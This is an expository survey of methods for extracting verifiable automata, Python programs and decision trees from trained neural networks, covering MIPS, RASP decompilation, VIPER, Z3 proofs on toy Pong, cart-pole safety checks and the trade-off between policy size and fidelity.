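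Da Silva and Yovine's transformer had learned to recognise balanced brackets. An earlier method for extracting such grammars assumes that the network rejects unbalanced strings and never queries it about them. Under that assumption, the extracted grammar had two rules and was exactly right for balanced brackets. When they dropped the assumption, the transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings. This proportion isn't an error rate, because the algorithm chose the queries and different queries can contain the same string. The two-rule grammar had looked like proof that the network was well trained, but it matched the network's behaviour only on the inputs that the earlier method tested.

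Newer work extends automata to the inputs agents receive. L* needs a fixed alphabet, whereas a controller reads numbers such as speeds and angles. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents an algorithm for very large or infinite alphabets. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata from the logs of language-model agents, without inspecting or querying the network, and uses them to predict failures and stop a run early.

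### MIPS: from hidden states to Python

An automaton with numbered states does not show what the states mean. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a program that goes further by turning a recurrent network into Python code. MIPS works in five stages, which the paper illustrates with binary addition. In this example, the network reads two binary numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and outputs the digits of the sum.

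The first stage trains networks of different sizes and keeps the smallest one that gets everything right.

The second stage simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights give identical behaviour. If one part of a network doubles a number and the next part halves it, removing both steps changes nothing. Training produces an arbitrary one of these sets, so MIPS converts it to a standard form in which the numbers in the state interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This makes the resulting program much easier to read. For the task "add the last five numbers", MIPS produced lines such as `next_d = -b+e-x+472` without this stage, but with it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

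The third stage recovers exact values from the network's states. In the addition network, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, which is what two true-or-false values would produce. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In other networks, the states lie on a regular grid and represent whole numbers. For example, if a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The values equal 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, so the network is storing 1, 2, 4 and 5.

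The fourth stage writes down the table of state changes. For addition, the two stored values turn out to be the digit to output and the digit to carry, and both depend only on how many ones there are among the two new digits and the previous carry:

| Number of ones | Digit to output | Digit to carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the last stage, MIPS looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop. If b is the carry and c and d are the new digits, the output is `b ^ c ^ d` (1 when the number of ones is odd) and the new carry is `b+c+d>1`. This is schoolbook addition in binary, which MIPS recovered from the weights without any human-written code to copy.

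Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for writing programs along with proofs about them, to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the Python program, not the network, but the program can now replace the network.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved only if the program was right every time. MIPS solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs and three attempts. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is nearly three years old and shows little about current models. The more lasting result is that MIPS failed on 30 networks even though they performed their tasks perfectly. All the networks tested did so, because the researchers had dropped any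 task that their networks could not learn.

Some of those failures were on very simple tasks. MIPS handled the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four, and addition in base 2 but not in base 3. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes. In some networks, the states were slightly noisy, so a few entries in the table were wrong. A person could still guess the formula from such a table, but MIPS needs a formula that fits every entry. Other networks, such as those that found the most common digit so far, stored their information as continuous quantities, which have no clusters or grid to recover.

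### Learned knowledge as code with a proof

The adder is a small example of a larger plan. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to learn algorithms, then running them as ordinary verified programs. They argue that networks are powerful because small changes in the weights change the result smoothly, so training can improve a network step by step, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such gradient to follow. Once training has found a good algorithm, a conventional program should run it just as efficiently. They consider large networks too messy to verify directly, although engineers have proved properties of some small ones.

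Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps:

1. discover the algorithm;
2. write the specification;
3. produce code that meets it;
4. prove that the code does.

AI would do most of this, but people would stay in charge of the specification. The result is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that a machine can check. Hardware would run a powerful program only if it came with such a proof. A proof is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find, and one existing proof checker is only 300 lines of Python, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the code and the proof.

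They argue that this is the only safe path. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile superintelligence may find it. But a proof that exists may be far too long for anyone to find, as Wurm's results on checking rules suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some components did not exist yet, and that an AI able to write out all its own knowledge as code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control. As an alternative, they propose having a second AI read the first one's weights and extract the code, which MIPS does on a very small scale.

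*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, sets out a wider framework. It combines a specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both. Much of the criticism is about the world model, because a proof covers only what happens in the model, and the model is always a simplification. One critic, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software would run as designed but had no proof that it would land.

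The response is that a model can be imprecise and still be reliable. It may be impossible to predict a temperature exactly but possible to guarantee that it stays below 50 degrees. The guarantee can also be a bound on a probability, or cover only a short period, after which the system has to pass verification again. Meanwhile, a monitor compares the model with what happens and switches to a safer backup if they diverge. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and adds that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need a monitor. The objection to the monitor seems unfair, since a guarantee that holds only while the model fits the world is still worth having, and the monitor shows when the model no longer fits. The objection about feasibility is harder to answer, because nobody has written a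 complete specification of "cause no harm", whereas one for adding binary numbers fits on one line.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks such software could not compete as a replacement for generally capable AI. This objection would fail if the knowledge in a large language model could be moved into code without much loss. MIPS provides little evidence either way, because none of the networks it worked on needed more than 81 numbers in its state.

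### Programs from transformers

Language models are transformers, so researchers have also tried to recover programs from them. A transformer uses attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. It also tends to store many features in overlapping combinations of numbers, which makes the features hard to separate.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by designing a transformer for extraction. Each attention unit can copy only a single value from one position, and tiny sub-networks with two inputs each do all the arithmetic. Training gradually turns soft choices about which values to use into definite ones. Afterwards, a program tests whether each attention unit follows a simple pattern, such as "copy the previous value", and fits a formula to each sub-network. For the task of checking whether exactly one of the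 last two bits is 1, it found x + y − 2xy, which is correct for all four combinations.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They reached only 99 percent on binary addition, so this method did not produce the adder that Michaud and colleagues had proved correct. They also gave close approximations on five tasks that MIPS cannot handle, which involve continuous quantities such as the height of a falling object. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives up some power for readability, and that tasks which pass information along a whole sequence may need more layers as the sequence grows.

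Most transformers that auditors examine will not have been designed for extraction. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work with small, ordinary GPT-2-style transformers. They first translate the whole network into a program in a language whose operations correspond to attention and the network's other parts. The translation is exact if one scaling step in the network can be replaced by a linear one, but the resulting program is enormous. They then remove every part whose removal hardly changes the output, and replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations where they can.

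One transformer finds the most frequent character in a string. Its full translation into a program has 16,201,616 lines, and the pruned version has three. The pruned program calculates each character's share of the string and uses that share directly as the character's score, so the most common character scores highest.

Whether this works depends on what the network has learned. Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150:

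| Type of task | Performance on longer inputs | Tasks | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | good | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms, such as sorting | poor | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | good | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | poor | 3 | 0 |

A program counts as recovered if it matches the network's predictions at every position that matters on at least 90 percent of inputs.

In these experiments, as in those of Weiss and colleagues, short descriptions come from networks that have learned the intended rule, but an auditor is more worried about networks that haven't. L* at least produces specific strings that a faulty network gets wrong. A failed decompilation produces no such examples, and it doesn't reliably indicate a faulty network, since decompilation also failed for five formal languages on which the networks performed well.

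Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but it may still contain small programs for particular tasks. The program they extracted for copying a string finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Researchers have already found attention heads in language models that do the same. Huang and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a language model.

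## A decision tree that replaces a game-playing network

An engineer who can't work out what a network computes can still use it to train a different policy that plays as well, prove properties of that policy, and run it in the network's place. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with VIPER, an algorithm that trains decision trees to imitate game-playing networks. They chose trees because trees can represent complicated policies and existing software can verify them quickly, and did not aim for readability.

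The network is still useful because trees are hard to train by trial and error. On a pole-balancing task (cart-pole), a method that trains a tree directly with reinforcement learning scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER scored 200 with a tree that contains a single test.

### Learning from the student's own games

One way to copy a network, the teacher, is to record its games and train a tree, the student, to predict its actions. Because the student's actions affect what it sees next, a small error can take it into a situation that none of the recordings contain, where it is likely to make another. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a student that errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher encounters can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps, rather than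 Tε. With one error per thousand decisions and 200 steps, that is up to 40 errors instead of 0.2.

This happened in a racing game whose track floats in space. A simple controller learned to steer by copying a human driver, but training it on more laps did not reduce how often it fell off. The laps were all very similar, so they contained little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner sometimes ended up right against one and stayed stuck because it had no example of how to get out.

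Their solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The student plays, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached, and the student retrains on these examples and all earlier ones. With one lap of driving per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In the fidelity formula, DAgger changes X, the set of inputs that count, from those in the teacher's games to those in the student's.

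### Some mistakes cost more than others

DAgger still treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues construct a game in which this goes wrong, and it is easiest to follow with concrete numbers. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. In the 98th room to the left, stairs lead down to a prize of 300 points. One room further left, the corridor ends, and so does the game, with no points. The last room on the right, 99 rooms from the start, holds a prize of 299.5 points. There is plenty of time, so the teacher always heads for the stairs. Compare two students:

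| Student | Rooms visited | Rooms where it agrees with the teacher | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 100 | 1 | 299.5 |

The student with a fidelity of 0.99 earns nothing because the one place it disagrees with the teacher is the room with the stairs, while the student with a fidelity of 0.01 does almost as well as the teacher.

To measure what a mistake costs, Bastani and colleagues use two quantities from reinforcement learning. V(s) is the total reward the teacher can expect from situation s onward. Q(s, a) is the total if the agent takes action a now and the teacher takes over afterwards. The cost of an action is then

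cost(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a)

Walking past the stairs loses 300 in reward. Going right loses nothing until the last step, because the teacher could still turn around in time, and the last step loses 0.5. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up over the student's own games, equal how much less reward the student gets than the teacher.

VIPER uses a simpler quantity that depends only on the situation:

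weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a

This is how much the worst available action would lose. Suppose that a pole-balancing teacher can expect another 150 points. If the pole is almost upright, a wrong push might reduce that to 149, so the weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall, a wrong push might leave only 5, so the weight is 145. The whole algorithm works like this:

1. The teacher plays a number of games. In later rounds, the latest tree plays them instead.
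2. The teacher network gives its action for every situation in those games, and VIPER adds the pairs to a growing pool.
3. VIPER draws a training set from the pool, choosing each example with probability proportional to its weight. The near-fall above is therefore 145 times as likely to come up as the near-upright moment.
4. A standard tree-learning program called CART fits a tree to this training set.
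5. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER tests all the trees and keeps the best.

TREPAN spends its questions where it expects to remove the most errors, whereas VIPER also takes into account what each error would cost.

The weight is a crude measure when there are more than two actions. In the corridor game, trying to go downstairs in a room without stairs ends the game immediately, so the worst action loses 300 in almost every room. VIPER would therefore give the room with the stairs no more weight than its neighbours. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by telling the tree-learning program how much each action loses in every situation. The problem cannot arise in cart-pole, because there is only one wrong push.

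Many networks also output a probability for each action instead of Q values. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. A situation where the network gives two actions 50 percent each gets a weight of 0, and one where it gives them 99 and 1 percent gets a weight of about 4.6. This weight measures how strongly the network favors one action over another, which may not match how much the choice affects the reward. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost, but the proof assumes convexity, a mathematical property that tree learning lacks, so the method is a heuristic for trees.

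The weights do not make up for a lack of games played by the student. On the video game Pong, Li and colleagues ran a version of VIPER in which the teacher played all the training games. The resulting tree scored −7.6, while the full method scored a perfect 21. Yet they judged the low-scoring tree to be as faithful to the network as their own successful tree.

### Pong

In Atari Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth for 21 rounds, so scores run from −21 to 21. The teacher in Bastani and colleagues' main experiment was a deep Q-network, which plays from screen images and scored 21 in all its test games. The tree instead received seven numbers taken from the images, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle. It also scored 21. They compared it with trees from DAgger, which counts all errors equally:

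| Score | Nodes in the smallest VIPER tree | Nodes in the smallest DAgger tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's tree becomes six times as large to gain the last point. Li and colleagues later reached a score of 21 with trees limited to a size of 80, so that score may require far fewer than 769 nodes.

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how Atari Pong works, so they could not prove anything about whole games. Instead, they measured robustness, which is how far the inputs can shift before the tree changes its action. This is straightforward for a tree because each leaf covers a range of values for each input, so robustness is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. For example, suppose the tree's current action is "stay", the ball's height is 8.5, and its speed is 2. If an "up" leaf covers heights above 10 and speeds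 below 3, the height has to rise by 1.5 to reach it. If no leaf with a different action is closer, the robustness is 1.5.

For each of five randomly chosen situations, the calculation took under 2.9 seconds with the VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds with the DAgger tree. Reluplex, a program that proves properties of networks directly, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

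These times are for two different policies. The teacher plays from images, so Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the seven numbers for Reluplex to check. Another network might have taken much more or less time. They also located the nearest change of action to within 0.1 for the network and 0.00001 for the tree, which if anything put the tree at a disadvantage. The experiment therefore shows that one Pong tree was much quicker to check than one Pong network, but not how much time extraction saves for a given network. Robustness is also little evidence of how well a policy plays, since a tree that always chose "stay" would be perfectly robust and would lose.

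*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) makes a fairer comparison, because its tree gives exactly the same output as the network for every input. The tree tests, one ReLU unit at a time, whether the unit passes on its sum or outputs zero, and skips any test whose result is already determined by earlier ones. Once every unit's state is known, the network's outputs are linear functions of the input, and the remaining tests find the largest output.

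Checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network on a task where a weak car must climb a hill, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. These trees are suitable only for automated checking, because every question combines all the inputs in a weighted sum and the number of questions grows steeply with the number of inputs, which makes them hard for people to read.

### A lost game in toy Pong

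To prove a claim about whole games, Bastani and colleagues wrote a simpler version of Pong with known physics. A wall replaces the opponent, and the player's paddle guards the bottom of a field 30 units wide and 20 high. The game ends if the ball gets past the paddle. They trained a network that survived all 250 steps in each of 50 test games, then used VIPER to extract a 31-node decision tree from it that also played perfectly.

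The goal was to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. It is enough to prove that a ball in the upper half of the field and moving down will be moving up again within 40 steps. The slowest ball moves one unit per step, so it needs 40 steps to cross the field twice. A ball that is moving up bounces off the top and comes down again from the upper half, so the same proof applies to every later bounce.

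They used Z3, a solver that takes a set of conditions on unknown numbers and either finds numbers that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. The conditions describe a lost game:

- At the start, the ball is in the upper half and moving down.
- Each state follows from the one before. The tree and the physics together divide all possible states into regions, and within a region the next state is a fixed linear formula of the current one. A typical condition is "if the state at step 6 is in region 3, then formula 3 gives the state at step 7".
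- The ball does not move up again within 40 steps.

If Z3 proves that no numbers fit, the tree cannot lose. Any numbers that do fit are a counterexample, because they describe a complete, replayable game that the tree loses.

Even a formula this short can contain an easily missed mistake. In the published NIPS reviews of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), one reviewer pointed out that the paper joins the conditions for the different regions with "or" when they need "and". An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a chain of them joined with "or" is almost automatically true and puts no limit on how the ball moves. With the printed formula, Z3 would have found "lost games" for any tree. The program must have used a stricter formula, since it later proved that two repaired versions never lose.

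Z3 found a game that the original tree loses. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. This failure had not appeared in the 50 test games, which the tree played perfectly. Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found a region of states where the tree's action was clearly poor. One repair added a question at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region. The other kept the tree unchanged and made the paddle one unit longer. Z3 proved that the player never loses with either repair, and every check took about 5 seconds.

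One NIPS reviewer asked why anyone would prefer changing the paddle to changing the policy. In a real machine, the equivalent might be a wider safety margin or a stronger motor. This can be a sensible repair, but it requires the owner to change the hardware. The reviewers' broader objection was that the strongest proofs require a full model of the environment, which is unavailable for most real problems.

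In this case a machine found the error, and people used the result to repair the policy. The tree had only 15 questions, so they could see which action was wrong and insert a better one.

### Why the proof does not cover the network

The original network did not lose the game that Z3 found, so the extraction had introduced the flaw. Bastani and colleagues add that the network might lose other games and that they had no way of knowing whether it would.

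A proof about the tree applies only when the tree is the policy in use, even if the network almost always chooses the same actions. The proof covers the states that the tree's own actions lead to. If the network takes a different action, the game can move into states that the tree would never have reached and that the proof does not cover.

An owner may still want to run the network for its higher score. On half-cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, the network scored 4,189 and the extracted tree, which had 9,757 nodes, scored 4,014. Bastani and colleagues report no proof for this tree, but if an owner verified such a tree and then deployed the network for the extra 4 percent, the proof would not cover the deployed policy. An auditor who receives a proof about an extracted tree therefore has to confirm that the owner has deployed the tree.

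There are ways to keep the network and still benefit from a proof. Chang and colleagues' exact conversion is one, since a proof about their tree also holds for the network. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, instead put a verified policy on standby. Let f be the network, g a simple policy made of linear formulas, and φ a set of states within which g provably stays and which contains no unsafe state. The combined policy is

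if every state that could follow f(s) is in φ, do f(s); otherwise do g(s)

The system stays safe whatever mistakes the network makes, because g takes over before the network can take the system out of φ. This guarantee depends on a correct worst-case model of how the environment responds to each action. It also requires g to be good enough to keep the system safe by itself, but g no longer has to match the network's performance. As the network improves, the algorithm trains a new g to imitate it and verifies that one too.

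### Ten steps of cart-pole, and two hundred

In the cart-pole test, the task was to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right. A decision tree with a single question scored a perfect 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that, from every starting position in a small range, the pole stays up for the first 10 steps of a 200-step run. The proof uses a linear approximation of the physics.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show in *VESPA* how much can go wrong after step 10. They used VIPER to extract 21 new trees for the standard version of the task, in which the cart must also stay on its track. Their verifier starts with a box containing all allowed starting states. It uses the tree's questions to split the box into pieces with one action each, computes where the physics moves each piece, and splits the results again at the next step. If no piece ever leaves the safe region, the tree is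 safe. Because the boxes are slightly too large, the method can reject a safe tree, but it never passes an unsafe one.

None of the 21 trees passed a 200-step check. König and colleagues simulated runs from 100 million starting states and found failures for 20 of the trees. Most of these trees did not play especially well, so the three that averaged at least 490 out of 500 points are more informative. All three passed a 10-step check, but two failed in simulation before step 200. One of those two failed from only 12 of the 100 million starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

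Proving safety over longer runs is difficult even for trees. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system controlled by a decision tree is safe, even if the system's physics is as simple as possible. With a fixed number of steps, the problem is solvable but PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than the co-NP problems Wurm describes. Even very small models can be difficult to verify. Chang and colleagues tried to verify the hill-climbing car with a single solver query covering the whole run, using a network with one hidden unit and the equivalent tree with three leaves. The solver needed more than 60,000 seconds once the run was longer than 38 steps for the network, or 64 for the tree.

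The box method gets further by moving one step at a time, but the number of boxes multiplies. König and colleagues used it to automate the kind of repair that Bastani and colleagues had made by hand. Their program traces each failing box back to an earlier moment when the policy might still have recovered, and starts half of the new training runs from there. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, although the average score fell from 496 to 423. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 attempts. On the hill-climbing task, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof for all 200 steps. The same loop without the counterexamples produced 46 proofs, so much of the benefit came from retraining and checking again.

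The trees in these repair experiments came from SYMPOL, a 2025 method that trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher network. If such methods keep improving, engineers will have less need to extract trees from networks and check how faithfully the trees match them.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether their cart-pole controllers were stable. A stable controller brings the cart and pole back to rest, with the pole upright, from any nearby start. They trained a network without the requirement to move right and extracted a tree that scored a perfect 200, but neither the tree nor the network was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so a policy that wobbled indefinitely could get the maximum score. Comparing the tree with the network could not have revealed this flaw, because it came from the reward.

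Proving stability required a different teacher, a controller that engineers calculate from the equations of motion. VIPER turned this controller into a tree with one question and a linear formula at each of its two leaves. To prove that the tree was stable, a program searched for an energy-like function that is zero when the system is at rest upright, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. The search took 3.9 seconds. The proof covers starting states in which the pole leans up to about 1.7 degrees, with similarly small limits on the other three readings, and it also relies on an approximation of the physics.

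### Trees that machines can check and people cannot read

A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 questions, far too many to remember, and the half-cheetah tree is over twelve times larger. Neither Bastani and colleagues nor the follow-up work tested whether people could use the trees to predict or correct an agent's behaviour.

Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, suggest that a person can easily simulate a model with a depth of up to about 10 and few inputs. They also measured the depth at which VIPER's trees stopped improving. It was 8 for cart-pole and 30 for Pong, so by this standard the best cart-pole trees are readable and the best Pong trees are not. (How much performance smaller policies give up depends on the task, which Kohler and colleagues have since studied with about 40,000 distilled controllers.)

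Part of the size comes from the kind of question these trees ask. A standard tree compares one input with one threshold, so it can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of many small steps. Vasic and colleagues add a linear formula that decides which of several small trees to use. For cart-pole, this reduced the whole policy to one rule: push right if

2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart speed + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × pole swing > −1

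and push left otherwise. The rule agreed with its teacher network more than 99 percent of the time. VIPER's best tree had a depth of 6 and agreed 97 percent of the time, and both scored a perfect 200. Z3 could verify the combined policies for the same 10 steps, but the time rose from between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two small trees to as much as 336 seconds with eight.

Other researchers have given up readability to get better policies. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) extends verification to policies that combine the outputs of many trees. A person can't be expected to follow such an ensemble, but a reasoning program built for ensembles can still prove properties of it.

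Small trees have the opposite weakness. One of the high-scoring cart-pole trees that König and colleagues found to fail had a depth of 3, so it contained at most seven questions. Anyone could memorise it and correctly predict every push. But the pole falls because of a long series of pushes and the motion they cause, and reading the tree does not show whether that will happen.

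## What small policies cost: 40,000 distilled controllers

A policy of seven questions is easy to memorise but may perform badly. Kohler and colleagues measured how much performance drops as policies get easier to read. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger expert networks on tasks ranging from simple control problems to Atari games. The small policies were linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (whose questions can combine readings, for example by subtracting one from another) and networks with very few units.

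Nobody could run a user study on that many policies, so Kohler and colleagues scored them by machine.

### Time per decision and size in bytes

Software libraries do a network's multiplications in large batches, often on special hardware, so a network can run quickly even when a person would need a long time to work through it by hand. To remove this advantage, Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain Python that performs one operation at a time. They then recorded each policy's time per decision and size in bytes as proxies for Lipton's two senses of simulatability, which are the work of following one decision and the work of taking in the whole policy.

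Decision time and size can rank policies differently. For a task with eight readings and four actions, a network with two hidden layers of four units has 76 adjustable numbers, and every decision uses all of them. A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 questions, but each decision uses only six. The tree is much quicker to follow, while the network fits in a dozen lines of arithmetic and makes a smaller file. Kohler and colleagues also found that trees look better on decision time and that small networks can look better on size. They report that their method leads to conclusions similar to those of user studies. But when the two scores rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, at most one score can match which policy people find easier.

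Neither score depends on whether the conditions mean anything to the reader. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extract a tree from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. An image-processing network first reduces the screen to 16 unnamed numbers. In one situation, the tree checks that F13 is above 0.81, that F7 is at most 1.97 and that F11 is at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. With only three comparisons, this decision would score very well on time. A reader can repeat the steps but can't tell what on the screen the policy is responding to. Meaningful names for the numbers, if anyone could work them out, would help the reader but make the file longer.

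A language model can also stand in for human readers by trying to predict a system's outputs from an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text classifiers. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, a language model given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7. It apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and explanations changed its answers very little. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the class names, but when they were hidden, the best-scoring "explanation" simply revealed them. A high score on such a test may therefore be a poor measure of how useful an explanation would be to a person.

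### The best form depends on the task

No form of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best trade-off between performance and readability on Pong, and a small network did on LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently. One possible reason is that a good landing depends on position, speed and tilt together. A network can add these up in a single unit, but an ordinary tree cannot. Kohler and colleagues also found that more readable policies sometimes perform better than less readable ones.

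None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game in which the agent receives 180 numbers at each step. Across tasks, the number of inputs was the main predictor of how readable the policies could be. Imitation may have missed a short policy that solves Seaquest, but the failure suggests that short rules may be hard to extract from agents with much richer inputs.

Results on LunarLander also depend on whether researchers look at fidelity or reward. Qian and colleagues copied one network into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the highest one:

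| Copy | Same action as the network | Reward, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The logistic regression copied the network less faithfully than the tree did, but earned over four times as much. The network was a weak player, so copying it more closely helped little. The logistic regression is therefore the better replacement for the network. The tree describes the network slightly better, but it is still a poor description because it is wrong in 22 percent of situations.

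In tests by Kohler and colleagues, the time needed to verify a network also rose steeply with its size. They used random queries that had no counterexample and did not time any trees, so the experiment supports keeping a network small but not converting it into a tree.

### Pruning a finished tree

Engineers can extract a large tree and prune it instead of training a small policy from the start. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from ten networks. On the simpler tasks, the trees did about as well as the networks. On two simulated robots, they did much worse even before pruning, with reward falling from 8,898 to 5,023 on half-cheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 on a two-legged walker.

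Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of pruning. The first cuts off everything below a chosen depth. The second stops at any node where nearly all the training examples have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, tests each cut by running the policy:

1. The tree plays, and the program counts how often it visits each node.
2. The program removes a batch of the least-visited nodes.
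3. The smaller tree plays again. If its reward has dropped too far, the program restores the nodes and tries half the batch.
4. Wherever two neighbouring leaves now give the same action, the program merges them.

On cart-pole, the last step of this process cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of reward. The results were less smooth on a version of LunarLander with adjustable engine power, where the teacher network scored about 262:

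| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

The 32-leaf tree has about 3 percent of the original tree's leaves and 87 percent of its reward. It also does better than trees four times its size. Some of this advantage may be real, because pruning can remove branches that fitted accidents in the training data. But the rewards have a spread of 90 to 165 points around each average, so an engineer who picks the 32-leaf tree because it scored well in one set of tests should expect a lower score in the next.

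Ringer and Tokic note that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so their program checks the reward after each cut. That check may still miss failures as rare as those König and colleagues found on cart-pole, because a branch that prevents them would look useless in any ordinary set of test games. An engineer who needs a safety proof therefore has to verify the tree after pruning.

The experiment measured readability only by leaf count. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure conditions, and that only user studies can settle this.

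### Fewer rules and higher fidelity

The trade-off between having fewer rules and having higher fidelity always holds in one narrow sense. Let F(k) be the highest fidelity that any set of at most k rules can reach on a given set of inputs. F(k) can never fall as k rises, because the best set of 50 rules is still available when the limit is 60. But this doesn't determine how quickly F(k) rises, and no practical method is sure to find the best set. If a method falls well short of F(k), a better one can produce both fewer rules and higher fidelity.

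Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, report such a case. Their main examples are citation datasets such as Cora, which contains 2,708 scientific papers on seven topics. A graph network predicts each paper's topic from the words in it and in papers up to two citation links away. Cavalcante and Rocha compared their own method, AXSGC, with an earlier one called LogicXGNN, and limited both to decision trees of depth 12:

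| Dataset | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |

On Cora, the average rule has about eight conditions with AXSGC and nine with LogicXGNN, so the shorter list does not hide longer rules.

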